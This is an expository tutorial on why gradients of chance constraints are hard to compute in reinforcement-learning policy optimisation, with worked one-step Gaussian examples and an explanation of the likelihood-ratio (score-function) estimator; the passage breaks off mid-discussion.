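# Why gradients of chance constraints are hard to compute in policy optimisation, and the standard workarounds

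## What a chance constraint asks of a policy, and where its gradient is needed

A chance constraint requires that an unwanted event happen with at most a stated probability. For example, a grid operator may accept an overloaded line on at most one day in twenty, and the designer of a delivery drone may accept a collision on at most one flight in ten thousand. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, credit the first such optimisation problem to Charnes and others (1958), and list later uses in economics, water management, chemical processing and power systems.

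In reinforcement learning, where a program learns to make better decisions by trial and error, a chance constraint applies to the policy, the rule that picks an action in every situation. Most policies today are neural networks, trained by moving their parameters along a gradient, the vector of derivatives of some quantity with respect to those parameters. Training under a chance constraint therefore requires the gradient of a probability. That probability seldom has a formula, and differentiating the success or failure of a simulated run instead almost always gives zero. Several methods get around this problem, but each introduces some noise, bias or excess caution.

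### Policies and trajectories

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At time t, the system is in state sₜ, the policy picks an action aₜ, and the system yields a reward r(sₜ, aₜ) and moves to state sₜ₊₁ with probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. An episode starts from a state s₀ drawn from a distribution μ and lasts T steps.

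The policy itself is random too: π_θ(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s (a probability density, if actions are continuous), and θ stands for all its parameters. One complete run, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T), is a trajectory, and its probability is a product with one policy factor and one dynamics factor for each step:

P_θ(τ) = μ(s₀) × ∏ₜ π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), with t running from 0 to T − 1.

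Only the policy factors contain θ. In most applications, they are also the only factors the training program can evaluate, because it can sample next states from a simulator or a robot but has no formula for P. Without a constraint, training would maximise J(θ), the expected sum of rewards over a trajectory.

### Three unsafe events

What counts as a violation is up to the designer, and three definitions are common.

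In the first, a trajectory is unsafe if any of its states falls outside a given safe set. A limit on the probability of an unsafe trajectory is a joint constraint. *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2022) defines a policy as (1 − δ)-safe if, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state of the trajectory lies in the safe set, where δ is the tolerance.

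An individual constraint requires that the state at time t be outside the safe set with probability at most δₜ. Even with one such constraint for every t, the joint violation probability, which is the probability that a run is unsafe at one or more steps, can vary widely. Suppose each of 100 steps is unsafe with probability 1%. The joint violation probability is 1% if the same 1% of runs is unsafe at every step, 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, if the steps are independent, and 100% if no run is unsafe more than once. Geng and Xie note that individual constraints are nonetheless easier to work with than joint ones. A joint constraint can always be rewritten as a single constraint on the worst margin over all steps, but taking that maximum may destroy structure that an algorithm could have used.

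The third definition suits harm that accumulates, such as wear or battery drain. Each step has a cost c(sₜ, aₜ), the total over the trajectory is C(τ), and the run is unsafe if C(τ) exceeds a limit ℓ. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) test their method on several tasks, including a simulated walking robot whose battery use may exceed 150 on at most 2% of runs. The joint event is the special case in which the cost is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, and ℓ is zero.

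All three fit one notation. Let the violation indicator I(τ) equal 1 if the trajectory is unsafe and 0 otherwise. Its mean is the violation probability,

p(θ) = E[I(τ)] = Σ_τ P_θ(τ) I(τ),

(an integral if states or actions are continuous), and the chance constraint is p(θ) ≤ δ. The parameters θ appear in the probability of each trajectory but not in its indicator.

A chance constraint may not limit the real risk of violation if the assumed distribution is wrong. *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* (2026) describes a stricter version for designers who distrust their model, in which the violation probability must stay below the tolerance for every distribution within a certain distance of the assumed one.

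### Why a limit on the average cost is a different requirement

Most work on safe reinforcement learning instead constrains the expected total cost, E[C(τ)] ≤ ℓ. An MDP with such a limit is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP).

Constraints on expected cost are attractive largely because of their algebra. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that expected rewards and expected costs add. If λ times the cost is subtracted from the reward at every step, the expected sum of the new rewards is exactly J(θ) − λE[C(τ)], so an algorithm that maximises summed rewards can handle the cost term without new theory. Lu and Yi (2026) give a second reason in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*. The expected cost is linear in the frequencies with which a policy visits each state-action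 pair, and with known dynamics the whole problem becomes a linear programme. A chance constraint has neither advantage. It depends on the distribution of entire trajectories, and the set of policies that satisfy it is generally not convex, so a policy halfway between two permitted ones may itself break the limit.

At the same cost limit, meeting a constraint on mean cost does not guarantee meeting a chance constraint, or vice versa. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example with a cost limit of 25. A policy incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within the limit, but it exceeds the limit in 10% of episodes and so fails a chance constraint with δ = 0.05. Conversely, a policy that incurs no cost in 97 episodes and a cost of 1,000 in the other three fails the average constraint with a mean of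 30, but its violation probability of 3% satisfies the chance constraint.

A policy can satisfy a limit on expected cost and still violate the joint constraint on every trip. For example, a car that scrapes a kerb exactly once per trip, at a cost of 1 per scrape, has an expected cost of 1 and a violation probability of 100%.

This is not only a matter of invented numbers. Tetteh and Fleming trained five standard algorithms on a simulated navigation task with hazards to avoid, again with a limit of 25, and ran each finished policy for 100 episodes. Only Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm that limits how far the policy may move at each update, kept its mean cost within the limit, at 19. Its ten worst episodes averaged 139. From those two figures it follows that the other ninety averaged about 6. The averages do not reveal exactly what share of episodes went over 25, so they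 are not a measurement of p(θ), but they do show a mean under the limit alongside some very bad runs. (The policy was also poor at its task, with a return of 2.9 where three of the other algorithms reached about 25.)

Papers on expected-cost methods often include guarantees of safety "with high probability", but these need not be guarantees that a chance constraint holds. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the guarantee is that, with high probability over the randomness of the learning process, every policy the algorithm tries satisfies the limit on expected cost. The cost of a single trajectory may still exceed that limit.

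### The term without a ready-made gradient

Suppose that a designer does want p(θ) ≤ δ. The simplest approach puts a fixed price λ > 0 on the violation probability and maximises

J(θ) − λ(p(θ) − δ).

Chen and colleagues start from this penalty form, written with the probability of staying safe, which changes nothing of substance. The Lagrangian is the same expression with λ, the multiplier, free to move: training looks for the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of the maximum over θ, and in practice raises λ while the constraint fails and lowers it while the constraint holds. Either way, each step on θ follows the direction

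∇J(θ) − λ∇p(θ).

The first term is routine to compute. The policy gradient theorem gives ∇J(θ) by weighting the gradient of log π_θ(a | s) for each action by the expected sum of the rewards that follow it.

The second term does not have that form, because the violation indicator is not a sum of per-step terms. Once a trajectory has visited one unsafe state, a second visit must add nothing. A per-step term that depends only on the current state and action cannot reflect the earlier visit, unless the episode ends at the first violation or the state records it. A limit on total cost raises the same problem, because one more unit causes a violation if the running total is at ℓ but has no effect if the total is already far above ℓ.

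In 2022, Chen and colleagues identified this missing expression for ∇p(θ) as the main obstacle. In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) added that more sophisticated algorithms don't avoid this obstacle, since CPO and similar methods also compute the gradient of every constraint. They suspect this is why the field settled on cumulative costs.

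"Missing" is a little strong, though, because the gradient exists under fairly mild conditions. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) write both total costs and violation indicators as the mean of some function of the whole trajectory, and obtain the gradient of any such mean from a general identity that they credit to Glynn (1990). The policy gradient theorem and the formula for ∇p(θ) are both special cases of this identity. It requires a bounded function, which an indicator always is, and a policy whose log-probabilities vary smoothly with θ and have bounded gradients. But the theory of summed rewards doesn't provide a way to compute ∇p(θ) from per-step rewards, so practitioners have to get a usable estimate some other way.

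### A one-step example with known answers

The following one-step problem has every element of a chance-constrained problem and can be solved by hand. The policy picks a number x = θ + ξ, where ξ is drawn from the standard normal distribution, so its single parameter θ is the average action. The reward is x, so J(θ) = θ. The outcome is unsafe if x exceeds 2, and the tolerance is δ = 0.05. Because there is one step, the joint and individual constraints are the same, and treating x as a cost with ℓ = 2 also gives the total-cost version.

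Here the violation probability does have a formula. Write Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and φ for its density. Then

p(θ) = P(ξ > 2 − θ) = 1 − Φ(2 − θ), and its derivative is p′(θ) = φ(2 − θ).

| θ | Violation probability p(θ) | Derivative p′(θ) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.0013 | 0.0044 |
| 0 | 0.0228 | 0.0540 |
| 0.355 | 0.0500 | 0.1031 |
| 1 | 0.1587 | 0.2420 |

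At θ = 0 the policy is unsafe on 2.3% of draws, which is below the 5% limit, so θ can increase to raise the reward. Since p(θ) rises with θ, the best permitted value is where p(θ) = 0.05. A standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 with probability 0.05, so 2 − θ = 1.645, which gives θ = 0.355.

The derivative gives an estimate of how far θ can move before the violation probability reaches the tolerance. From θ = 0, a straight line with slope 0.0540 reaches the tolerance at about θ = 0.50, but the true violation probability there is 6.7% because the curve steepens on the way. Even an exact gradient is only local information, so an algorithm that relies on it has to take short steps or check the violation probability after each step.

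The penalty form works well near the solution but badly far from it. Its derivative is 1 − λφ(2 − θ), which is zero at θ = 0.355 when λ is about 9.70. With λ = 5, the local maximum is at θ = 0.82, where 12% of draws are unsafe; with λ = 18.5, it is at θ = 0, which is safer than necessary and gives zero reward. For every fixed λ, the penalised objective grows without bound as θ increases, because the penalty can never exceed 0.95λ while the reward is unbounded. At λ = 9.70, gradient ascent from θ = 0 converges to 0.355, but from any start above 3.645 it moves towards ever larger actions that are almost certainly unsafe. This example illustrates the warning by Chen and colleagues in their 2023 paper that a fixed λ does not in general recover the solution of the constrained problem.

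This example has a single linear constraint with Gaussian noise, which Geng and Xie describe as possibly the only kind of chance-constrained problem that is easy to solve. When the policy is a neural network and the environment is a simulator, no formula for p(θ) or p′(θ) is available. The closed form is used here only to check other methods. At θ = 0, a method that uses only sampled values of x should return a value close to 0.0540.

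## Why the gradient of a satisfaction probability is hard to compute

The satisfaction probability is 1 − p(θ), so its gradient is −∇p(θ), and the same obstacles apply to computing both. Most of these obstacles rule out one convenient method but leave others available. A lack of randomness is worse because it can leave no useful gradient to estimate.

### No closed form does not mean no estimate

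The violation probability is an integral over the unsafe trajectories, and it has a formula only in special cases. One such case is Gaussian noise with safety limits that are linear in the noise. Van Ackooij and Henrion (2016) explain in *(Sub-) Gradient formulae for probability functions of random inequality systems* that the partial derivatives then reduce to values of Gaussian distribution functions, which existing software computes to a controlled precision. A linear system under a linear policy can be such a case. The reduction fails when the limits depend on the noise nonlinearly, as they generally do when a neural network picks the actions.

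Numerical integration on a grid is feasible only for tiny problems. A drone flight of 100 steps with three random numbers per step requires a 300-dimensional integral, and a grid with ten points per dimension would have 10³⁰⁰ points. In most applications the program also has no formula for the dynamics P, so it could not evaluate the integrand.

Neither problem prevents us from estimating p(θ) or its gradient from samples. An estimator is unbiased if its average over all possible samples equals the quantity it estimates. The share of unsafe runs among N simulated ones is an unbiased estimator of p(θ), regardless of the dimension or how opaque the simulator is. The likelihood-ratio estimator, which weights each outcome by the policy's score, is an unbiased estimator of ∇p(θ). ∇J(θ) has no closed form in most problems either, and practitioners routinely estimate it from samples.

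Researchers sometimes conflate "no closed form" with "no unbiased estimator". Chen and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the "absence of explicit expressions" for the gradients in the abstract of their 2023 paper, and in the next sentence they report that their earlier work supplies one. The two statements are compatible if "explicit expression" means a formula whose value can be estimated from trajectories, which they had found missing from the literature on safe reinforcement learning. Their expression is an average over trajectories, so there is still no closed form.

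### The derivative comes from the boundary

A small change in θ can alter p(θ) only through trajectories that cross from safe to unsafe or back. To turn this into a formula, collect all the random draws behind a trajectory in one vector w, with a density q(w) that does not depend on θ. Let g(θ, w) be the amount by which the trajectory exceeds the safety limit, so that g is positive if the trajectory is unsafe and negative if it is safe with room to spare. In the one-step example, w is the single draw ξ and g = θ + ξ − 2. Then

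p(θ) = ∫ q(w) dw, taken over the region where g(θ, w) > 0,

and, if g is smooth and its boundary well behaved,

∇p(θ) = ∫ q(w) × ∇_θ g(θ, w) / ‖∇_w g(θ, w)‖ dS(w), taken over the surface where g(θ, w) = 0.

Here dS(w) is an element of area on that surface. The ratio of gradients is the speed at which the surface advances into the safe region as θ changes, and q(w) is the density of the draws there. Integrating their product over the surface gives the probability that changes sides per unit change in θ. Uryasev (1991), in *Differentiation Formula for Integrals over Sets Given by Inequalities*, traces surface formulas for a single inequality back to a 1975 paper by E. Raik. *Differentiation of probability functions* (1995) covers the same kind of derivative for the probability that a system survives, which engineers need.

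In the one-step example, the surface is the single point ξ = 2 − θ. Both gradients of g equal 1, so the formula gives φ(2 − θ). At θ = 0 this is φ(2) = 0.0540, which is the correct value.

For a joint constraint, the surface has a separate piece for each step. The piece for step 10 contains the draws whose trajectory just touches the limit at step 10 and stays safe at every other step. A run that grazes an obstacle at step 10 and then hits a wall at step 40 contributes nothing to the gradient, because it would be unsafe even without the graze.

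The surface formula is hard to use because a random draw lands exactly on the surface with probability zero, which is why Uryasev calls such formulas inconvenient for computation. To find points on the surface, a program would have to solve g(θ, w) = 0 in hundreds of dimensions. Van Ackooij, Pérez-Aros and Soto (2023), in *Probability functions generated by set-valued mappings*, write that they know of no concrete implementation of the classical general gradient formulas. This may slightly understate the older work. The foreword to Uryasev's 1991 paper mentions that the results were used to calculate sensitivities of risk functions, and Uryasev (1995), in *Derivatives of probability functions and some applications*, discusses a shut-down problem with sensors. However, these problems have known equations, unlike a neural policy in a black-box simulator.

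Uryasev's way round the difficulty is to replace the surface integral by an integral over the whole unsafe region. Suppose that every draw shifts a little as θ changes, in such a way that draws on the boundary stay on the boundary. In the shifted coordinates the region no longer moves, and θ affects only the density. If H(θ, w) is a matrix that describes such a shift, it must satisfy H∇_w g + ∇_θ g = 0, and the gradient becomes

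∇p(θ) = ∫ div_w(q(w) H(θ, w)) dw, taken over the region where g(θ, w) > 0.

The divergence, div_w, measures how much the shift thins out or concentrates the density at each point. In the example, an increase in θ lowers the boundary value of ξ by the same amount, so H = −1 and the integrand is ξφ(ξ). The derivative at θ = 0 is therefore the mean of a variable that equals ξ on unsafe draws and 0 on safe ones. Unsafe draws make up 2.28% of the total and have an average ξ of 2.37, so the derivative is 0.0228 × 2.37 ≈ 0.0540.

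So a program can estimate the boundary term from ordinary draws, even if none of them lies on the boundary. Uryasev's version requires the derivatives of g, so the model must be differentiable. The likelihood-ratio estimator removes that requirement by using the randomness of the policy, and in this example it has the same integrand as Uryasev's.

### Why differentiating the samples gives zero

Machine-learning software computes most gradients by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to every operation in a program. It is tempting to apply it directly to the observed frequency of violations. In the one-step example, draw ξ₁, …, ξ_N, hold them fixed, and write

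p̂(θ) = (1/N) × (the number of i for which θ + ξᵢ > 2).

As θ rises, each draw changes from safe to unsafe at θ = 2 − ξᵢ, so p̂ is a step function of θ. Its derivative is zero except at the N jumps, where it does not exist. More samples make the steps smaller, but they are still flat. With a million draws, p̂ at θ = 0 is very close to the true violation probability of 0.0228, but its slope is 0 instead of the true 0.0540.

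Differentiating sample by sample works for the reward. The reward on each draw is θ + ξᵢ, which has derivative 1, and the derivative of J(θ) = θ is also 1. The method assumes that the derivative and the expectation can be exchanged, so that the derivative of E[I] equals the expectation of the derivative of I. For the indicator, the expectation of the derivative is zero.

The usual condition for the exchange concerns the difference quotient (I(θ + ε) − I(θ))/ε. As ε shrinks, its size must stay below some fixed random variable with a finite mean. The quotient for the reward always equals 1, so it passes. The quotient for the indicator at θ = 0 behaves quite differently:

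| ε | Share of draws that become unsafe | Quotient on those draws | Mean quotient over all draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00597 | 10 | 0.0597 |
| 0.01 | 0.000545 | 100 | 0.0545 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000540 | 1,000 | 0.0540 |

As ε shrinks, the mean of the quotient approaches the correct derivative, but fewer draws contribute to it, each with a larger value. On any given draw except ξ = 2, the quotient is zero once ε is small enough, so taking the limit on each draw before averaging gives zero instead of the correct derivative.

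The finite-difference method fixes ε at a small nonzero value and uses the mean quotient as the estimate. This is valid but takes a lot of computation. At ε = 0.01 the quotient has a variance of about 5.45 per draw, so it takes over 180,000 draws to bring the standard error down to 10% of the derivative. A smaller ε reduces the bias but raises the variance in proportion to 1/ε. Each parameter also needs its own perturbation, so a network with a million parameters would need a million such estimates for a single gradient.

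Contador, Pérez-Aros and Vilches (2024), in *Differentiability and Approximation of Probability Functions under Gaussian Mixture Models*, reject the average of sampled indicators for a related reason. It is a step function of the decision variables, and they want a continuous approximation because the true probability is continuous under their assumptions. Another remedy is to smooth the indicator before differentiating it, which gives a nonzero derivative but introduces some bias.

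### Safety multiplies over time, while rewards add

The indicator that an entire trajectory is safe is a product of indicators, one per step:

1 − I(τ) = ∏ₜ 1[sₜ is safe].

A single unsafe state makes the product zero, whatever happens before or after. Rewards, by contrast, add up, and much of reinforcement learning relies on this. The Bellman recursion computes the value of a state as the expected immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. This value does not depend on how the system reached the state, because past rewards do not change the value of future ones. Under a chance constraint the past matters, because an earlier violation, or the cost already incurred, changes how the next step can affect the outcome.

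The violation probability can also be nonlinear in the frequencies with which a policy takes each action, whereas a linear programme requires linearity. For example, a robot making two deliveries takes a risky shortcut with probability a₁ on the first and a₂ on the second. Each shortcut costs 1 and the cost limit is ℓ = 1, so a run is unsafe only if the robot takes both. The state does not record whether it took the first. The expected cost is a₁ + a₂, which is linear in the action frequencies, but the violation probability is the product a₁a₂.

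The set of permitted policies is not convex either. With δ = 0.05, a policy that always takes the first shortcut and never the second satisfies the constraint, and so does a policy that does the reverse. The policy halfway between them takes each shortcut half the time and is unsafe on 25% of runs. All three policies have an expected cost of 1.

Gradient methods can therefore stop at a poor solution. Suppose the first shortcut saves one minute and the second saves two. The policy with a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0.05 just satisfies the constraint and saves 1.10 minutes on average, and no small permitted change improves it. The policy with a₁ = 0.05 and a₂ = 1 saves 2.05 minutes on average, but an algorithm that makes only small, permitted improvements cannot reach it from the first policy.

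Extra memory solves part of the problem. A robot that flips a coin for the first shortcut, and takes the second only if it skipped the first, uses each shortcut half the time and never breaks the limit. Another policy with the same frequencies breaks it 25% of the time, so action frequencies on the original states do not determine the violation probability on their own. Lu and Yi prove that, in a finite problem, adding a rounded remaining budget to the state restores a Bellman recursion for the violation probability. For a joint constraint on unsafe states, one extra bit recording whether a violation has occurred is enough.

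Additivity is thus lost because of how the state is chosen, not because of the chance constraint itself. Restoring the recursion still does not make the best policy easy to find. Lu and Yi assume access to a planner that can solve the constrained problem, and they do not claim that it would run in polynomial time. They do show that a harder computation need not require more data when each state and action has only a few possible successors. For these problems, they prove upper and lower bounds on the required number of samples that match up to logarithmic factors.

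The set of permitted decisions is sometimes convex. In the one-step example, it is the half-line θ ≤ 0.355. The probability itself cannot be a concave function of the decision unless it is constant, as Van Ackooij, Pérez-Aros and Soto point out, because a nonconstant concave function on an unbounded space falls without limit and a probability cannot go below zero. A classical theorem by Prékopa guarantees that the permitted set is convex at every tolerance for problems with a suitable log-concave structure, and newer results on "eventual convexity" guarantee it once the required probability of safety is high enough. These results cannot be relied on in policy optimisation, because the weights of a neural network affect a trajectory in too complicated a way.

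### Violations are rare

Even a correct estimator has little to work with if nearly every run is safe. The violation indicator has mean p and variance p(1 − p), so the observed frequency over N independent runs has variance p(1 − p)/N. Dividing by p² gives its relative variance:

(1 − p)/(pN).

For small p, this is close to one divided by the expected number of violations, so it depends almost entirely on the number of unsafe runs in the batch.

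At θ = 0 in the example, p = 0.0228, and a batch of 100 draws contains 2.3 violations on average. The observed frequency of violations has a relative variance of 0.43, so its standard error is 65% of p. About one batch in ten contains no violations (0.9772¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.10). On such a batch the observed frequency is zero, and so is the basic likelihood-ratio estimate of the gradient, because it multiplies each draw's score by a violation indicator that is zero. An algorithm that relies on this estimate will push θ upwards as if there were no constraint.

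The number of runs required for a standard error of 10% grows quickly as the probability falls:

| Violation probability | Runs for a 10% relative standard error |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,900 |
| 0.0228 | 4,300 |
| 0.0013 | 77,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000,000 |

The last row corresponds to the drone designer who accepts a collision on one flight in ten thousand. A million simulated flights would give one reasonably accurate estimate of p(θ) for one setting of the parameters, and training may require thousands of updates. These figures apply to runs sampled from the policy itself. Other methods can need fewer runs, for example by sampling dangerous runs more often and correcting the estimate for it.

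### When the derivative vanishes or does not exist

All the methods above rely on ∇p(θ) existing and being large enough to be useful, which depends mainly on the noise. If the policy and the environment are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, every run with the same θ has the same outcome, so the violation probability is either 0 or 1. In the one-step example without noise, it is 0 up to θ = 2 and 1 beyond, so its derivative is zero on either side of the jump and undefined at the jump.

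Small noise is nearly as bad. If ξ has standard deviation σ instead of 1, then

p(θ) = 1 − Φ((2 − θ)/σ) and p′(θ) = φ((2 − θ)/σ)/σ.

| σ | p′ at θ = 0 | Best permitted θ (δ = 0.05) | p′ at that θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0540 | 0.355 | 0.103 |
| 0.5 | 0.00027 | 1.178 | 0.206 |
| 0.2 | 4 × 10⁻²² | 1.671 | 0.516 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | does not exist |

As the noise shrinks, the derivative approaches zero almost everywhere and becomes large in a narrow band around the limit. With σ = 0.2, a policy at θ = 1.3 is unsafe on 0.02% of draws, and a straight-line prediction from there puts the violation probability at θ = 2.1 at about 0.4%, when it is actually 69%. On the unsafe side of the limit, at θ = 4, nearly every draw is unsafe and the derivative is again 4 × 10⁻²², so the algorithm has almost no indication of which way to move θ.

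This is likely to come up in practice because less noise permits a higher reward. In the table, the best θ rises from 0.355 to 1.671 as σ falls from 1 to 0.2. An algorithm that can adjust both θ and σ can therefore increase the reward by reducing σ, but doing so removes the gradient it depends on.

If a policy keeps some noise, p(θ) is differentiable under the mild conditions that Mestres and colleagues place on the policy's log-probabilities. The shape of the unsafe region does not matter, because θ affects only the action probabilities. Their bound on the gradients of the log-probabilities is not strictly necessary. In the one-step example with σ = 1, the gradient of the log-density is ξ, which is unbounded, but p′(θ) still exists for every θ.

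A deterministic policy in a noisy environment needs more care, because θ now moves the boundary of the unsafe region itself. Most of the mathematical literature on chance constraints deals with this setting. Hantoute, Henrion and Pérez-Aros (2017), in *Subdifferential characterization of probability functions under Gaussian distribution*, summarise the usual assumptions: g must be differentiable, the constraints must satisfy a regularity condition, and the set of noise values that lead to a safe outcome must be closed and bounded. The last assumption is restrictive. It fails even in the one-step example, where every draw below 2 − θ is safe, so the safe set is unbounded.

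For Gaussian noise and mixtures of Gaussians, Contador and colleagues manage without boundedness. They prove that the probability is continuously differentiable near a decision x if the function g(x, z) that defines the constraint satisfies the following conditions:

- It is continuously differentiable, and convex in the noise z.
- It is negative by some fixed margin when the noise takes its mean value, so that the average case is strictly safe. (For a mixture, this must hold at the mean of almost every component.)
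- Its gradient with respect to the decision grows at most exponentially in the noise: ‖∇ₓg(x, z)‖ ≤ a exp(b‖z‖) for some constants a and b, for all decisions near x.

The one-step example meets all three conditions for θ < 2. A neural policy will often fail the convexity condition. The theorem then does not apply, but the policy's violation probability may still have a gradient.

A satisfaction probability can jump even when the constraint function and the noise distribution are smooth. Hantoute and colleagues give an example in which an outcome is safe if rξ ≤ 0, where r is the decision and ξ is standard normal. The function rξ is smooth, but the probability of safety is 0.5 for every nonzero r and 1 at r = 0. If r is the noise level of a policy whose average action lies exactly on the safety limit, the violation probability stays at 50% however small the noise becomes, then drops to zero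 when the noise vanishes. The example fails the second condition above because the average case lies on the limit, not inside it.

Van Ackooij and Henrion give another counterexample, in which the problem comes from having several constraints. With the lower limit held at −1, an outcome is safe if ξ is at least −1 and at most both x₁ and x₂. Its probability is min(Φ(x₁), Φ(x₂)) − Φ(−1). At x₁ = x₂ = 0, lowering x₁ reduces the probability at a rate of φ(0) = 0.399, but raising x₁ changes nothing, because x₂ is still the upper limit. The probability therefore has no gradient there, even though the constraints are linear and the safe set is the bounded interval from −1 to 0. Uryasev's theorem excludes such cases because it requires constraints that bind at the same boundary point to have linearly independent gradients with respect to the noise, and here both gradients equal 1.

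*Generalized gradients for probabilistic/robust (probust) constraints* (van Ackooij, Henrion and Pérez-Aros, 2019) identifies unbounded noise and simultaneous inequalities as the two basic sources of nonsmoothness. A joint constraint on a trajectory has at least one inequality per step, so the satisfaction probability may have kinks when the policy is deterministic. Kinks are much less of a problem than jumps. Van Ackooij and Henrion show that, for Gaussian noise and constraints convex in it, a growth condition like the one above keeps the probability locally Lipschitz wherever the constraints hold strictly at the mean of the noise. Near such a point, the probability changes at a bounded rate and has an informative gradient almost everywhere. A step function also has a gradient almost everywhere, but that gradient is zero, and an unbiased estimator would correctly return zero. If there is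 no noise anywhere, the designer has to add some or replace the indicator with a different function.

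## Estimating the gradient by weighting outcomes with the policy's score

When a policy picks its actions at random, the likelihood-ratio method can estimate ∇p(θ) without smoothing the violation indicator or finding the boundary of the unsafe region. Differentiating sampled outcomes with the random draws held fixed gives zero, so the method instead holds the trajectories fixed and uses how their probabilities change with θ.

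### From the violation probability to an average over trajectories

In the sum p(θ) = Σ_τ P_θ(τ) I(τ), the indicator does not depend on θ, so it is a constant when we differentiate:

∇p(θ) = Σ_τ I(τ) ∇P_θ(τ).

A program can't estimate this sum by simple averaging yet, because each term contains ∇P_θ(τ) where an average would have P_θ(τ). The derivative of a logarithm fixes this. Since ∇log P_θ(τ) = ∇P_θ(τ) / P_θ(τ), we can replace ∇P_θ(τ) by P_θ(τ) ∇log P_θ(τ), which gives

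∇p(θ) = Σ_τ P_θ(τ) I(τ) ∇log P_θ(τ) = E[I(τ) ∇log P_θ(τ)].

The gradient on the right still seems to require the dynamics, which are part of P_θ(τ). But the logarithm turns the product of probabilities into a sum:

log P_θ(τ) = log μ(s₀) + Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) + Σₜ log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

Only the policy terms contain θ, so the gradients of the others are zero. What remains is the score,

S(τ) = Σₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ),

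and the result is

∇p(θ) = E[I(τ) S(τ)].

Lu and Yi derive the gradient this way, trajectory by trajectory, for constraints on total cost. The dynamics still determine which trajectories occur, but a program only has to sample those trajectories. The indicator can be discontinuous because the derivation never differentiates it.

In the one-step example, the log-density of the action x is −(x − θ)²/2 plus a constant, so the score is x − θ, which equals ξ. The action x = 2.5 is unsafe whatever θ is, but its density rises by 28% as θ rises from 0 to 0.1. The score at θ = 0 is 2.5, so the predicted rise for this step is 2.5 × 0.1, or 25%. The estimator averages ξ over all draws, counting 0 for the safe ones. Uryasev's formula led to the same average, 0.0540.

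The derivation divides by P_θ(τ), so it fails if a change in θ makes previously impossible actions possible. Suppose x is uniform between θ − 1 and θ + 1. At θ = 1.5, a quarter of draws exceed 2, and this share grows at a rate of 0.5 per unit of θ. But the density inside the interval doesn't depend on θ, so the score is zero on every draw and the estimator returns zero. Gaussian policies with a fixed spread avoid this problem because they give every action a positive density.

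### The procedure

To estimate the gradient at the current θ:

1. Run the policy for N episodes, in a simulator or on the real system, and store the states and actions.
2. For each trajectory τᵢ, set Iᵢ = 1 if it was unsafe and Iᵢ = 0 otherwise.
3. Add up the gradients of log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) over the steps of the trajectory to get its score Sᵢ.
4. Average the products: (1/N) Σᵢ Iᵢ Sᵢ.

The average of the Iᵢ also estimates p(θ), which a Lagrangian method uses to adjust its multiplier. After updating θ, the program has to collect new trajectories, because the formula averages over runs of the current policy.

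Automatic differentiation can do steps 3 and 4 together. The program differentiates (1/N) Σᵢ Iᵢ Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ), treating the indicators and the sampled actions as constants. It's easy to forget to treat the actions as constants. In the example, if the program computes x as θ + ξ and lets the derivative pass through x, then x − θ is ξ, the log-density no longer depends on θ, and the gradient is zero again.

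The same trajectories can be used to estimate the gradients of both the reward and the constraint. In *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Montenegro, Papini and colleagues (2024) multiply each trajectory's score by a single number that combines its total reward with its weighted constraint terms. For one chance constraint, this number is the total reward minus λI(τ), where I(τ) is 1 if the total cost reaches the limit and 0 otherwise. Their framework handles other kinds of constraint by replacing I(τ) with a different function of total cost.

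They also offer a version for policies whose actions are deterministic. It draws the policy's parameters at random from a distribution, runs one episode with each draw, and uses the score of that distribution instead of the score of the actions. Training then adjusts the parameters of the distribution. This supplies the randomness the estimator needs, but it changes what the constraint limits, because the violation probability is now an average over the drawn policies as well as over episodes. If one drawn policy in twenty crashes on every run and the others never crash, the average is 5%, but a designer who deploys a single draw has a one-in-twenty chance of deploying a policy that always crashes.

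Montenegro and colleagues tested both versions on a simulated swimming robot, with five training runs for each. With random parameters, the robot incurred lower costs under a chance constraint than under a limit on average cost. They describe the difference with random actions as not very significant.

### The theorem for joint safety, and whether it was the first

Chen and colleagues proved the corresponding formula for a joint constraint in 2022. Their theorem assumes that the starting state s₀ is safe. Let G₁ equal 1 if all the later states s₁, …, s_T are safe, and 0 otherwise. Then

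∇P(every state is safe | s₀) = E[G₁ Σₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) | s₀], with t running from 0 to T − 1.

When the starting state is safe, G₁ equals 1 − I(τ), so this is the formula derived above with safe trajectories in place of unsafe ones. In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave the single-trajectory estimate G₁S(τ) the name SPG-REINFORCE. SPG stands for "safe policy gradient", and REINFORCE is Williams's 1992 policy-gradient algorithm, which multiplies scores by rewards in the same way.

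Their proof is longer than the path-by-path derivation. It splits the gradient of the probability of staying safe after the first action into the effect of θ on the first action and its effect on all later ones. It then splits the effect on later actions in the same way, and repeats this until the last step. The 2023 paper builds on a related quantity, the probability of staying safe from a given state and action onwards, which a safety critic learns to estimate.

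The 2022 paper describes its result as, to its authors' knowledge, the first explicit gradient expression for probabilistic constraints. That claim seems too broad given two earlier works, although they dealt with different events.

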